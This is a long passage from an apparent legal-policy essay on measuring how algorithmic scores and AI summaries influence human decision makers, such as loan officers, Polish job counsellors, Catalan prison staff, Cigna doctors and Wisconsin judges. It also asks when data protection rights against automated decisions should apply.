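Nobody can observe the AI's influence in a single case, because only one of the two decisions, with the score or without it, takes place. An officer who has seen the 11 per cent cannot go back to deciding without it, and a colleague who decides the file without the score may simply be stricter or more lenient. The officer may not know which factor was decisive either. But a bank can estimate the AI's average influence over many cases.

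### Hiding the score at random

Suppose the bank takes 1,000 new applications, picks 500 at random and shows its officers the score only for those. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average. If officers refuse 310 of the files with a score (62 per cent) and 270 of those without (54 per cent), showing the score has raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

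*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses this design to study errors. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate its officers' full error rate. The paper proves that random assignment still reveals the difference between the error rates with and without AI.

The average can hide changes in opposite directions. If the refusal rate rises by 8 percentage points, the score may have turned 8 approvals in every 100 files into refusals, or it may have turned 20 approvals into refusals and 12 refusals into approvals.

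It also matters what "without the score" means. The comparison could be with an officer who has never used the score, or with one who has used it for a year but doesn't see it today. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate these cases. They are mainly interested in outcomes such as patients' health, but their method works for refusals too. Suppose the refusal rates are as follows:

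| Officers' experience of the score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Have never had it | 50% |
| See it for the first time | 55% |
| Have seen it on every file for a year | 65% |
| Had it for a year and have just lost it | 58% |

The global effect, which is the difference between always having the score and never having it, is 15 points. It consists of an immediate effect of 5 points and a habituation effect of 10 points as officers get used to the score. The "skilling" effect is the 8-point difference that remains between officers who have lost the score and those who never had it.

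If the bank hides the score on an occasional file from its experienced officers, it will find a difference of 7 points, from 65 to 58. For a right that concerns the output in a particular case, 7 is arguably the correct figure. The other 8 points are background AI influence, which affects the officers' decisions even on files they decide without the software. The whole effect of introducing the score is therefore 15 points, and a bank that reported it as 7 would understate it by more than half.

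Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with this kind of adaptation. They propose giving some people the tool throughout, withholding it from others, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. A large bank could do this, but a bank with six loan officers would have too few people.

### Why agreement proves so little

Suppose the software recommends refusal in 300 files and officers refuse 285 of them. As with SCHUFA's scores, the officers may be deferring to the software or may share its judgment. To find out which, the bank needs to know how many of these files its officers would have refused unaided. It can estimate this by having the software score files without showing officers the results, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment.

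| | Officers who think like the software | Officers who defer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the recommendation | 285 | 285 |
| Refusals without it | 270 | 120 |
| Decisions the AI changed | 15 | 165 |
| Share of the 285 refusals due to the AI | 5% | 58% |

The last row matters most to a refused applicant. If a civil court asked whether the software had more likely than not caused the refusal, the answer would be yes for the deferential officers and no for the others, even though their agreement rates are the same.

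These figures assume that the AI only adds refusals. But a recommendation to refuse might also make an officer read the file more closely, find the translator's new contract and approve the loan. At most, all 15 approvals in each column could have happened this way, in which case the software changed 45 decisions in the first column (30 to refusals and 15 to approvals) and 195 in the second (180 and 15). The difference between the two groups of officers remains large, but the exact numbers depend on an assumption that can't be checked from the totals alone.

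Researchers often ask people for an answer before and after showing them the AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The officers whose own judgements mostly match the software's would have approved 30 of the 300 files unaided and switched to its answer on 15 of those, so their reliance is 50 per cent. The deferential officers switched on 165 of 180, or 92 per cent. This measure is undefined when the person and the AI agree from the start. It also depends on an honest first answer, and writing one down may make an officer more reluctant to change it.

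*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure reliance on AI. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, so even a good measure from this research may not apply to an experienced loan officer.

### The weight of advice

For estimates, as opposed to yes-or-no decisions, psychologists have a simple measure. In their experiments a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final one. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* sets out the usual formula:

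weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent, sees a score of 30 per cent and settles on 25. The officer has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the score, so the weight given to the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it completely. Studies typically report averages of about 0.3, though *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert.

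The formula divides by zero if the advice equals the first estimate. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, excluded 2.33 per cent of answers for this reason. A small gap between the advice and the first estimate can also inflate the weight. An officer who starts at 10, sees 11 and ends at 13 has a weight of 3, which is why *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* leaves out gaps below five units.

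If the officer starts at 10, sees a score of 30 and drops to 8, the weight is −0.1. Researchers commonly replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, as *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* did for 2.67 per cent of its observations. This keeps odd answers from distorting the average, but it records an officer who reacted against the score as one who ignored it. An average of 0.5 can mean that every officer moved halfway to the score, or that half of them copied it and half ignored it.

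A more basic problem for a legal test is that the weight of advice measures how far an estimate moves, not whether the decision changes. The translator's bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 8 per cent. The officer who moved from 10 to 25 would have refused anyway, so the advice changed nothing for the applicant, despite a weight of 0.75. Another officer might start at 7, see 11 and settle on 8.5. The weight is only 0.375, but the advice turned an approval into a refusal.

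### Decisions made in stages

So far the officer has seen every file, but software often decides which files a person sees. Suppose 5,000 people apply for a job, software cuts them to 200, and a manager reads those applications and hires 20. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired, even though the manager never saw the applications of 4,800 (96 per cent) of the 4,980 people it rejected.

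*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines what such processes mean for Article 22. A process can have adequate human input overall even though some of the people being assessed get none. It is unclear which step counts as "the decision", and whether Article 22 concerns effects a step could have or only those it does have. An early automated step can rule out an outcome before any person is involved, and focusing on the final step can lead people to overlook this. In a review of the paper for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt regards this focus on the final decision as perhaps the most significant problem.

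The hiring example also shows the limits of measuring the AI's influence by changed outcomes. If the manager would have picked 20 people without the software too, at most 20 of the 4,800 applicants it filtered out lost a job because of it. Yet no person considered any of the 4,800. A right meant to ensure that people are heard should cover all of them, and counting who reached a person would establish this without an estimate of influence.

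British guidance takes this approach. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* treats automatic rejection below a pass mark as a solely automated decision, and does the same when a manager rejects candidates above the mark without considering every application. If the manager in the example read only the top 60 applications and rejected the other 140 with a click, the number of automated rejections would rise from 4,800 to 4,940.

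The ICO makes an exception for yes-or-no screening questions, such as whether the applicant may work in the UK, because a person decided in advance what each answer would lead to. The exception is convenient for employers but hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance, since nobody looks at those applicants either.

### Override rates, time and planted errors

Few organisations run randomised trials, but many could count how often their staff overrule the software. In the example with 300 files, both groups of officers overrule it in 15 files, or 5 per cent, so the override rate cannot show whether officers reached the same judgment as the software themselves or deferred to it. A high rate does show that officers can disagree with the software. A rate of zero is suspicious if the bank knows from complaints that the software often makes mistakes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends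 the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation.

A low override rate can also mean that reviewers are afraid to correct the system. The Dutch authority describes Polish employment offices where staff were told in a handbook that the system recorded every correction. Staff who feared punishment for mistakes rarely corrected anything. The authority warns that monitoring may make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, so measuring overrides can reduce their number.

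Time per case is more useful for identifying bad reviews than for confirming good ones. An officer who closes a forty-page file after ten seconds did not read it on that occasion. But an officer who spends twenty minutes on it may have spent them looking for reasons to support the AI's recommendation. The Dutch authority recognises that no standard time would suit every kind of decision.

The authority also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. Planted cases need a comparison group, just as real ones do, because reviewers may make some wrong decisions without deferring to the AI. Suppose the bank creates 20 fictional applications that deserve approval, attaches recommendations to refuse, and finds that its officers refuse 12. If similar officers refuse 5 of the same 20 without any recommendation,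 the recommendation accounts for only 7 of the 12 refusals, or 35 percentage points of the 60 per cent refusal rate.

Even then, the test covers only the kind of error the bank thought to plant. An officer might catch a misplaced comma every time and still follow a score that is slightly too high for self-employed people. Officers may also work more carefully if they suspect a test.

In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect official testing to range from checklists to experiments of this kind. A checklist can confirm that officers have training and an override button, but it takes an experiment to show whether these affect their decisions.

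### What a person could have changed

Another approach is to examine how the software and the person fit together. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) divides set-ups into trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction. It bases this division on computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. It models the software as an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause and get an answer from an outside source, in this case a person.

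The important concept is a "real query". The program makes one only if different answers would send it down different paths and could lead to different outputs. The power to stop the program doesn't count. The three set-ups then have exact definitions:

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The input fixes the output, whoever is watching, so the program computes a "total function" by itself.
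- In an endpoint action there is exactly one real query, and the answer becomes the output. This is a "many-one reduction", in which the program turns the whole problem into a single question for the person.
- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, potentially without any limit. This is a "Turing reduction", in which later questions can depend on earlier answers.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. It may offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. Or it may start from "I want to visit my sibling", ask a series of questions and then suggest the train. A fixed list of questions adds less than it seems to, because answering twenty yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to choosing once among 1,048,576 options.

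This classification depends on what the person could change, even if they never change it, so an officer in version 5 who always answers "refuse" still performs an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues seem inconsistent on this point when they discuss the SCHUFA ruling. They argue that a lender who looks only at the score has turned an apparent endpoint action into trivial monitoring, because a program could easily do the same. But by their own definition, the query was real if the lender could have answered differently.

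They acknowledge that their categories are hard to verify in practice. A program might request an answer it could compute itself, such as 1 + 1, or request a judgment and then ignore it. An inspector can test for the second case by rerunning the program with a different human answer. This works because software can usually repeat a calculation under the same conditions, whereas the officer cannot decide the same file again without remembering it.

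Involved interaction gives people the most power over a decision, but it also makes the AI's influence hardest to trace. If an officer discusses the translator's file with a chatbot over fifteen messages, each reply affects the next question. Chiodo and colleagues warn that even a complete log may not be enough to tell whose contribution produced the result. A bank could still estimate the chatbot's average effect by giving it to some officers and not others.

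### Influence without a number

In version 3, the AI summary omits the translator's two-year contract but makes no recommendation, so the bank cannot calculate an agreement rate, override rate or weight of advice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes how a system can steer people by filtering and framing the options they see.

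An automated system can cause trouble by leaving out a fact, even when it gives no bad advice. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the fire alarm system at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris reported a fire in April 2019 without specifying exactly where it was. A guard climbed to the wrong attic, and staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first alert. Poor training and slow procedures also contributed.

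The definition of AI influence also covers omissions, and random assignment can measure their effect. The bank could write two summaries of one fictional file, identical except that only one mentions the contract, and give each to 20 officers. If 6 refuse when the summary mentions the contract and 15 when it doesn't, the omission raised refusals from 30 to 75 per cent. To test its summaries in general, the bank could give some officers the summary and others the full file.

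It is hard to know which omissions to test. Somebody has to compare the summaries with the original files, and deciding which omissions are important is partly a matter of judgment. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models' output can be partly correct or subjective, which complicates the usual measurements. A summary that calls the translator's income "unstable" may be defensible and still influence the officer.

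### Records and the burden of proof

The translator has a letter of refusal, and the bank holds almost all the other evidence. To reconstruct the officer's contribution, an investigator would need the score, the version of the model that produced it, any summary the officer saw, and the times at which the officer opened each document. A provisional judgment recorded before the officer saw the score would be more valuable than any of these, because it is the closest evidence of what the officer would have decided without the score.

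Organisations may lack this evidence even about themselves. Most of the employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on its scores. One manager was told in training to review every score but only glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them.

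Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider how a court could prove automation bias under the EU's main law on AI. One decision is rarely enough evidence, re-running the process as an experiment would probably cost too much, and many decisions have no agreed correct answer to measure the bias against. They expect courts to depend on experts who review records and time stamps. The AI's influence is easier to prove than automation bias in one respect, because showing that a score affected a refusal doesn't require knowing whether the refusal was right.

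Because nobody can observe the second decision, whoever bears the burden of proof will lose many disputes. The Austrian credit case showed how heavy that burden is for the person affected. If the bank bears it, the right will cover most decisions in which an officer saw a score and followed it. The EDPS favours a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This is practical advice, not a reading of the law, and the presumption applies only after someone has established heavy reliance.

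One possible way to use averages comes from British asbestos cases. Some workers developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and doctors could not tell which employer's fibres were responsible. The courts held each employer that had materially increased the risk liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Chiodo and colleagues suggest similar reasoning when a person and an AI system together cause harm.

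A right to human review would depend on whether the software materially increased the chance of refusal. In the example with 300 files, the recommendation raised that chance from 40 to 95 per cent among the deferential officers, but only from 90 to 95 per cent among the others. A court can't award part of a review as it can part of the damages, so the law would still need to set a minimum increase. But the bank can measure how much the recommendation raised the chance of refusal.

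The bank should bear the burden, because it chose the software, controls the records and can hide scores from its officers at random. A small lender can't run a trial with 1,000 files, and it would be unreasonable to require one. Instead, it could have its officers record a judgment before they see the score, or it could give the translator a review. A review takes twenty minutes a file, so it would probably cost less than a dispute over the score's influence.

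## How far do people follow AI advice when the final word is theirs?

People who are allowed to overrule a machine differ greatly in how often they do it. Clerks in Polish job centres changed an algorithm's result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, while a judge in Wisconsin departed from a risk score in about 1 in 4. So whether a decision signed by a person is a human decision depends on who signs it and under what conditions. Most of the evidence comes from systems that are simple by today's standards, such as points tables and lists of rules. Most of the experiments predate the language models that now summarise files and draft decisions.

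### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, every public job centre in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups. A counsellor interviewed each person and filled in a 24-item questionnaire, and the program added up the points. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, more than 22 points put someone in the second group, which could apply for the widest range of help. More than 59 points put them in the third, which in practice got very little beyond free health insurance.

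Counsellors could accept or refuse the program's result. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider it in detail, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision.

The staff seem to have accepted the results for some reason other than trust in the program. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. If people can follow a program's advice while thinking little of it, training them to be more sceptical may not change much.

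Staff could also affect the outcome without a refusal being recorded. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas reports that many clerks accepted the computer's result, others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person hoped for. Since formal refusals were so rare, much of this adjustment probably took place in the questionnaire.

One question, for example, asked whether the person expected to find work soon. The answer "I have no chance" scored 7 points, while the answer that they had a chance but needed the job centre's support scored 0. Suppose someone with 55 points from the other questions said, "I won't find anything without your help." The counsellor could reasonably tick either box. The person would get either 62 points and hardly any help, or 55 points and access to training and subsidies. In both cases the counsellor would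 appear in the statistics as having accepted the program's result.

### Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prisons have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate several risks, including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend violently. The full version rates each risk as low, medium or high. The results inform decisions about leave, transfers and parole, but staff don't have to follow them. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites an estimate by Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, that the result matches the decision of the "validators", the staff who approve each assessment, in at least 95 per cent of cases. Camps gave this estimate in an interview, and no published count supports it.

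Interviews with prison staff suggest that the figure partly measures how often validators agree with their own earlier judgments. Alemán Aróstegui's *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (2023) reports that psychologists, lawyers, educators and social workers each write short pieces of evidence about the factors in their field. A validator uses this evidence to decide which factors are present, the program calculates the risk, and the validator closes the assessment. The validator has therefore made most of the judgments behind the result before seeing it.

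The rules require the whole team to rate the factors together. All but one of the professionals Alemán Aróstegui interviewed said the validator does it alone, and most blamed a lack of time. The two validators in the study had little direct contact with the prisoners they rated, which made it harder for them to notice errors in the evidence.

Staff sometimes influence the score itself. Two interviewees said that colleagues occasionally word the evidence to push a later rating in a particular direction. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, heard something similar in discussion groups with justice department staff. These professionals sometimes "compensate" a high value on one factor with a low value on another, so that the final score fits their own view of the prisoner.

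If a psychologist has already concluded that a prisoner is low risk and fills in the form to produce that result, the match does not show that the psychologist deferred to the program. A 95 per cent match may therefore overstate how far staff follow it. But this hardly helps the prisoner, because the psychologist's opinion now looks like an independent measurement. Some of the psychologists worried that judges might discard their written reports in favour of the program's result.

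A prisoner who wants to challenge that result has little basis for doing so. Judges treat the prison administration as the decision maker, according to AlgorithmWatch. Before the SCHUFA ruling, the law professor Alejandro Huergo told the organisation that Article 22 of the GDPR has "a big hole" for such cases.

### American insurance claims

The most extreme documented case comes from health insurance in the United States, where many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Cigna's software, called PXDX, checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which the company accepts the test or treatment. It flags the claims that don't match, and doctors sign the refusals in batches.

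In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. Together, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours. At twenty minutes a file, the time allowed for a careful review in the loan example, they would have taken 100,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. But former Cigna doctors confirmed that they used it to refuse claims quickly, and the former executive whose team created it said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

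The records don't show how many flagged claims the doctors approved, so nobody can calculate an override rate from them. The missing rate hardly matters here, because no doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The Polish and Catalan figures, by contrast, have several possible explanations.

Cigna's internal documents also help explain why the company wanted such quick signatures. A properly reviewed refusal could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding to the PXDX list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without opening any files. It estimated that this would let it refuse more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The duty to involve a doctor had protected patients as long as the doctor's time was expensive, but it gave them very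 little protection once a signature took a second.

A second human review did not necessarily help either. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PXDX refusal.

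### Judges who overrule the score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a very different result. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age and criminal history, estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen half. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the counts from the trial's interim data, which lead to these percentages:

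| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended release without it | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it, and showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. If the trial had recorded only the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, the judge might have seemed to follow it three times out of four. If every change was towards the recommendation, it altered about one decision in eighteen, and the judge would score about 19 per cent on the reliance measure, which counts how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own is different. The overall rate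 of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendation made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others.

Following the formula more often would probably have made the decisions worse. Seeing the formula's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the formula alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crimes. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. In 2024, the researchers also tested a language model as a replacement for the judge, and it too did worse. Because of its date, that test is weak evidence about current models.

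Judges in two other states showed similar independence. Megan Stevenson examined Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Their bail decisions changed noticeably at first, but releases rose only slightly, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores did affect sentences, but that judges made an exception for young defendants. Being young raises the score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency.

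When the Virginia judges departed from the score, they were considering blame rather than the risk it measured, so their departures were not simply prediction errors. Human decision makers are supposed to contribute this kind of disagreement, but a study that measured only predictive accuracy would count it as a mistake.

Neither state assigned the scores at random, and Portela and colleagues point out that in studies of this kind it is hard to separate the effect of a score from other changes at the time. The Dane County trial avoids that problem but covers only one county. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research on criminal courts and concludes that AI has so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

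### Are people with AI better than either alone?

The Dane County judge did better than the formula. In many other tasks the machine does better than the person, and someone who keeps overruling it makes the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for a general pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many tested several set-ups, which gave 370 comparisons.

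The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, so they could combine experiments that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
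| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the stronger of the two alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, and whether the person or the AI was stronger explained a good part of the variation.

One set of experiments in the collection shows how this happens. It drew participants from the same pool and used the same interface for several tasks, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, but always accepting its advice would have raised that to 73 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent, so always accepting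 its advice would have lowered their score by 17 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting the AI's mistakes. If so, reviewers are most useful where the software is weakest, and less useful in the work that organisations most want to automate, where it already does better than the staff. Models have improved greatly since June 2023, so they probably now do better than people at more tasks.

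The collection is a poor guide to AI summaries such as the one in version 3 of the loan example. About 85 per cent of its comparisons concern a choice between fixed options, usually with the AI recommending one. Another 10 per cent concern creating something, such as a text or an image. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance. Deciding a loan from an AI summary falls between the two kinds of task, because the AI writes the text and the officer makes the choice. A well-written summary could count as a success in a writing experiment and still lead the officer to the wrong decision by leaving out the translator's contract.

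### Why people defer

In the field records, people followed the less systematic tool more often. Civil servants mostly wrote the Polish questionnaire, and a statistician revised it slightly. It had little in common with a statistical prediction, yet counsellors accepted its results almost without exception. The Wisconsin score came from a more systematic attempt at prediction, and the judge often ignored it. Working conditions seem to explain this difference better than accuracy does, although the two settings differ in so many ways that no single cause can be isolated.

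In all three field records, the people making the decisions lacked time. Counsellors in Poland had no time to think about the profiles, Catalan validators had no time to meet their teams, and Cigna's doctors could sign 50 refusals in ten seconds. Time pressure makes people more likely to accept the machine's result, because accepting it usually takes a single click, while disagreeing means finding evidence and often writing an explanation.

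Disagreeing with the AI can also be personally risky, as the Polish staff feared. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared their PXDX cases, so a doctor who opened the files would have looked slow. Martínez Cristóbal argues that Spanish officials who use risk programs such as RisCanvi set their own judgment aside partly because of automation bias and partly because their institutions press them to be cautious.

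In prisons, false alarms can far outnumber correct warnings. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an official audit of the RisCanvi risk-assessment program, found that the full version gave a high-risk rating to only 28 per cent of the prisoners who later reoffended violently, and to 10 per cent of those who did not. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend violently, close to the low overall rate of reoffending the audit describes. The program would rate 14 of these 50 as high risk, along with about 95 of the other 950.

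An official who refuses parole to all 108 people rated high risk will keep 94 people in prison who would not have reoffended violently, and nobody will find out who they were. An official who goes against the program's rating and paroles one of the 14 who would reoffend may have to explain that decision to a court or a newspaper. The other 36 reoffenders were rated medium or low risk, so an official who released them could point to the program's rating. Making officials answerable for their decisions can easily increase their deference to the program if they have to answer only for the mistakes they make by disagreeing with it.

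The order in which people see information has a subtler effect. Portela and colleagues asked participants to estimate the risk that a released prisoner would return to prison, then showed most of them an algorithm's estimate and let them revise their own. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a participant had given a higher risk estimate to a random person who returned to prison than to a random person who did not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

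In one round with online workers, people who were shown the algorithm's estimate as a percentage improved from 0.58 to 0.67. The advice may account for little of that gain, because a comparison group that never received any advice scored 0.65. Portela and colleagues suspect that people put less effort into a first answer if they expect help with the second. The comparison group had only 17 members, so the difference between the groups could be chance. Still, a loan officer who records a provisional judgment knowing that the software's answer will follow may reach a different judgment than they would have without it.

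Explanations of the AI's output are a popular remedy, and several laws on automated decisions require them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor telling people how confident the AI was made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Some explanations could still work, since this result is an average over many designs. But a bank that adds a list of reasons to the translator's score can't assume its officers will now notice when the score is wrong.

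The evidence on expertise is mixed. Portela and colleagues also tested 68 data scientists, criminologists and prison professionals, who predicted better than the online workers. In later discussions, the data scientists said they tended to settle halfway between their own estimate and the algorithm's. The criminologists and prison professionals sometimes did the same but kept their first estimate when they felt confident. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, however, the type of participant made no significant difference. Experts may also rely too little on software. Portela and colleagues cite research in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was more accurate than they were.

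Several participants in the discussion groups said they rushed through the first cases and slowed down only when the algorithm's estimate was far from their own. This suggests that agreement with the algorithm is more dangerous than disagreement. If the translator's officer has a vague impression that freelancers are unreliable and the score then supports it, nothing prompts the officer to look again.

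### When following the machine is reasonable

Automation bias means following a machine too much, and how much is too much depends on how good the machine is. Suppose the bank's software gets 95 of 100 loan files right. An officer who accepts every result makes 5 mistakes. Another officer overrules the software in 10 files, which corrects 3 of its mistakes but changes 7 correct results to wrong ones. This officer makes 9 mistakes, because 2 of the software's mistakes also remain.

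If wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals are equally bad, overruling the software helps only if the officer is right more than half the time when doing so. With software that is 70 per cent accurate, the officer has to find files in which the chance of a mistake is above 50 per cent instead of the usual 30. With software that is 95 per cent accurate, the usual chance is only 5 per cent, so the officer needs much stronger evidence of a mistake. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful approval, the officer should overrule a refusal whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in three.

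This creates a problem for the idea of meaningful human involvement. A skilled reviewer of accurate software could meet every condition for such involvement and still almost never disagree with the software, partly because a competent reviewer knows that it is usually right. That reviewer might override it as rarely as a Polish counsellor who had no time to think.

Requiring reviewers to disagree in some minimum share of cases would be a bad solution, since they would have to invent disagreements. The opposite solution is to count any informed decision to follow the software as a human decision. As the software improves, more decisions will then carry a human signature that changes nothing. This shouldn't bother people who value the right only because it makes decisions more accurate. But people who think applicants ought to be heard have good reason to object, because an officer can know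 that the software is right 95 per cent of the time without learning anything about the translator.

A more promising approach is to ask what the person contributed to the decision besides agreement. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in most of the decision tasks they covered, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the last word. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned them different parts of the work in advance. In those three, the person and the AI together did somewhat better than either alone, but three experiments are too few to prove anything.

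At the translator's bank, the software could estimate the risk while the officer checked the facts, called the translator and entered the new two-year contract. The officer might turn several refusals a month into approvals without ever overruling a score, because the software would be scoring better information. An inspector who counted only overrides would miss those approvals, just as the Polish statistics did not record whatever counsellors did with the questionnaire.

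Officers who can correct the inputs can also enter facts selectively to get the score they want, as the Catalan interviews show. The bank would need to record each change, the evidence for it, and the score before and after. An inspector could then tell an officer who had found a missing contract from one who had adjusted the income figure until the software produced the desired score.

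## Should any use of AI trigger the right?

Under the broadest trigger, the right covers any decision in which the person deciding uses AI, whether or not the AI makes any difference. An inspector would need to know only that the translator's officer had looked at the score, not whether the officer deferred to it, ignored it or adjusted the inputs until the score was the one they wanted. The right would cover every joint decision in the loan example, including version 2, in which the officer only asks a chatbot what a rule means.

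A rule triggered by any use of AI can either entitle people to a human review whenever AI played a part in a decision about them, or forbid decision makers to consult AI at all. The closest existing examples are prohibitions. One is nearly fifty years old and binds French courts, and another bound some of the paper reviewers for a machine-learning conference in 2026.

### The French law of 1978

Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is the final text of the data protection law that France enacted on 6 January 1978. Its second article covers decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. Courts may not use automated processing that defines someone's profile or personality as the basis ("fondement") for such decisions, while government offices and private companies may not use it as the sole basis ("seul fondement").

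An office or a bank could therefore combine a personality profile with other evidence, but a court presumably could not, because the rule for offices would not need the word "sole" if "basis" already meant the only basis. On this reading, a French judge may not consider a risk score even as one factor among several, although judges in Wisconsin may do so after *Loomis*.

Later accounts often blur the difference between the rule for courts and the rule for offices and companies. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, writes that the law stopped court decisions from resting "solely" on automated processing, but that is the rule for offices and companies. A French minister's reply to a parliamentary question, *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2019), calls the court rule the main guarantee against a fully algorithmic justice system. The rule does prohibit such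 a system, but a judge who writes every word of a judgment can also break it by relying on automated processing.

The rule for courts is still in force, now in Article 47. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, quotes the current wording in its December 2025 *Charte d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle au sein de la juridiction administrative*. The rule covers processing intended to evaluate aspects of a person's personality, and it still uses the word "basis" without "sole". The rule for other decisions is now close to Article 22 of the GDPR.

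Parliament debated the scope of the court rule when it adapted the law to the GDPR in 2018. Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL104*, objected that a ban on court decisions based on profiling protects people less than a ban on those based on any automated processing of personal data. But Forteza's own text, written for another article of the same law, also covered only processing meant to evaluate someone's personality, so it would not have applied to a program that summarises the evidence in a contract dispute.

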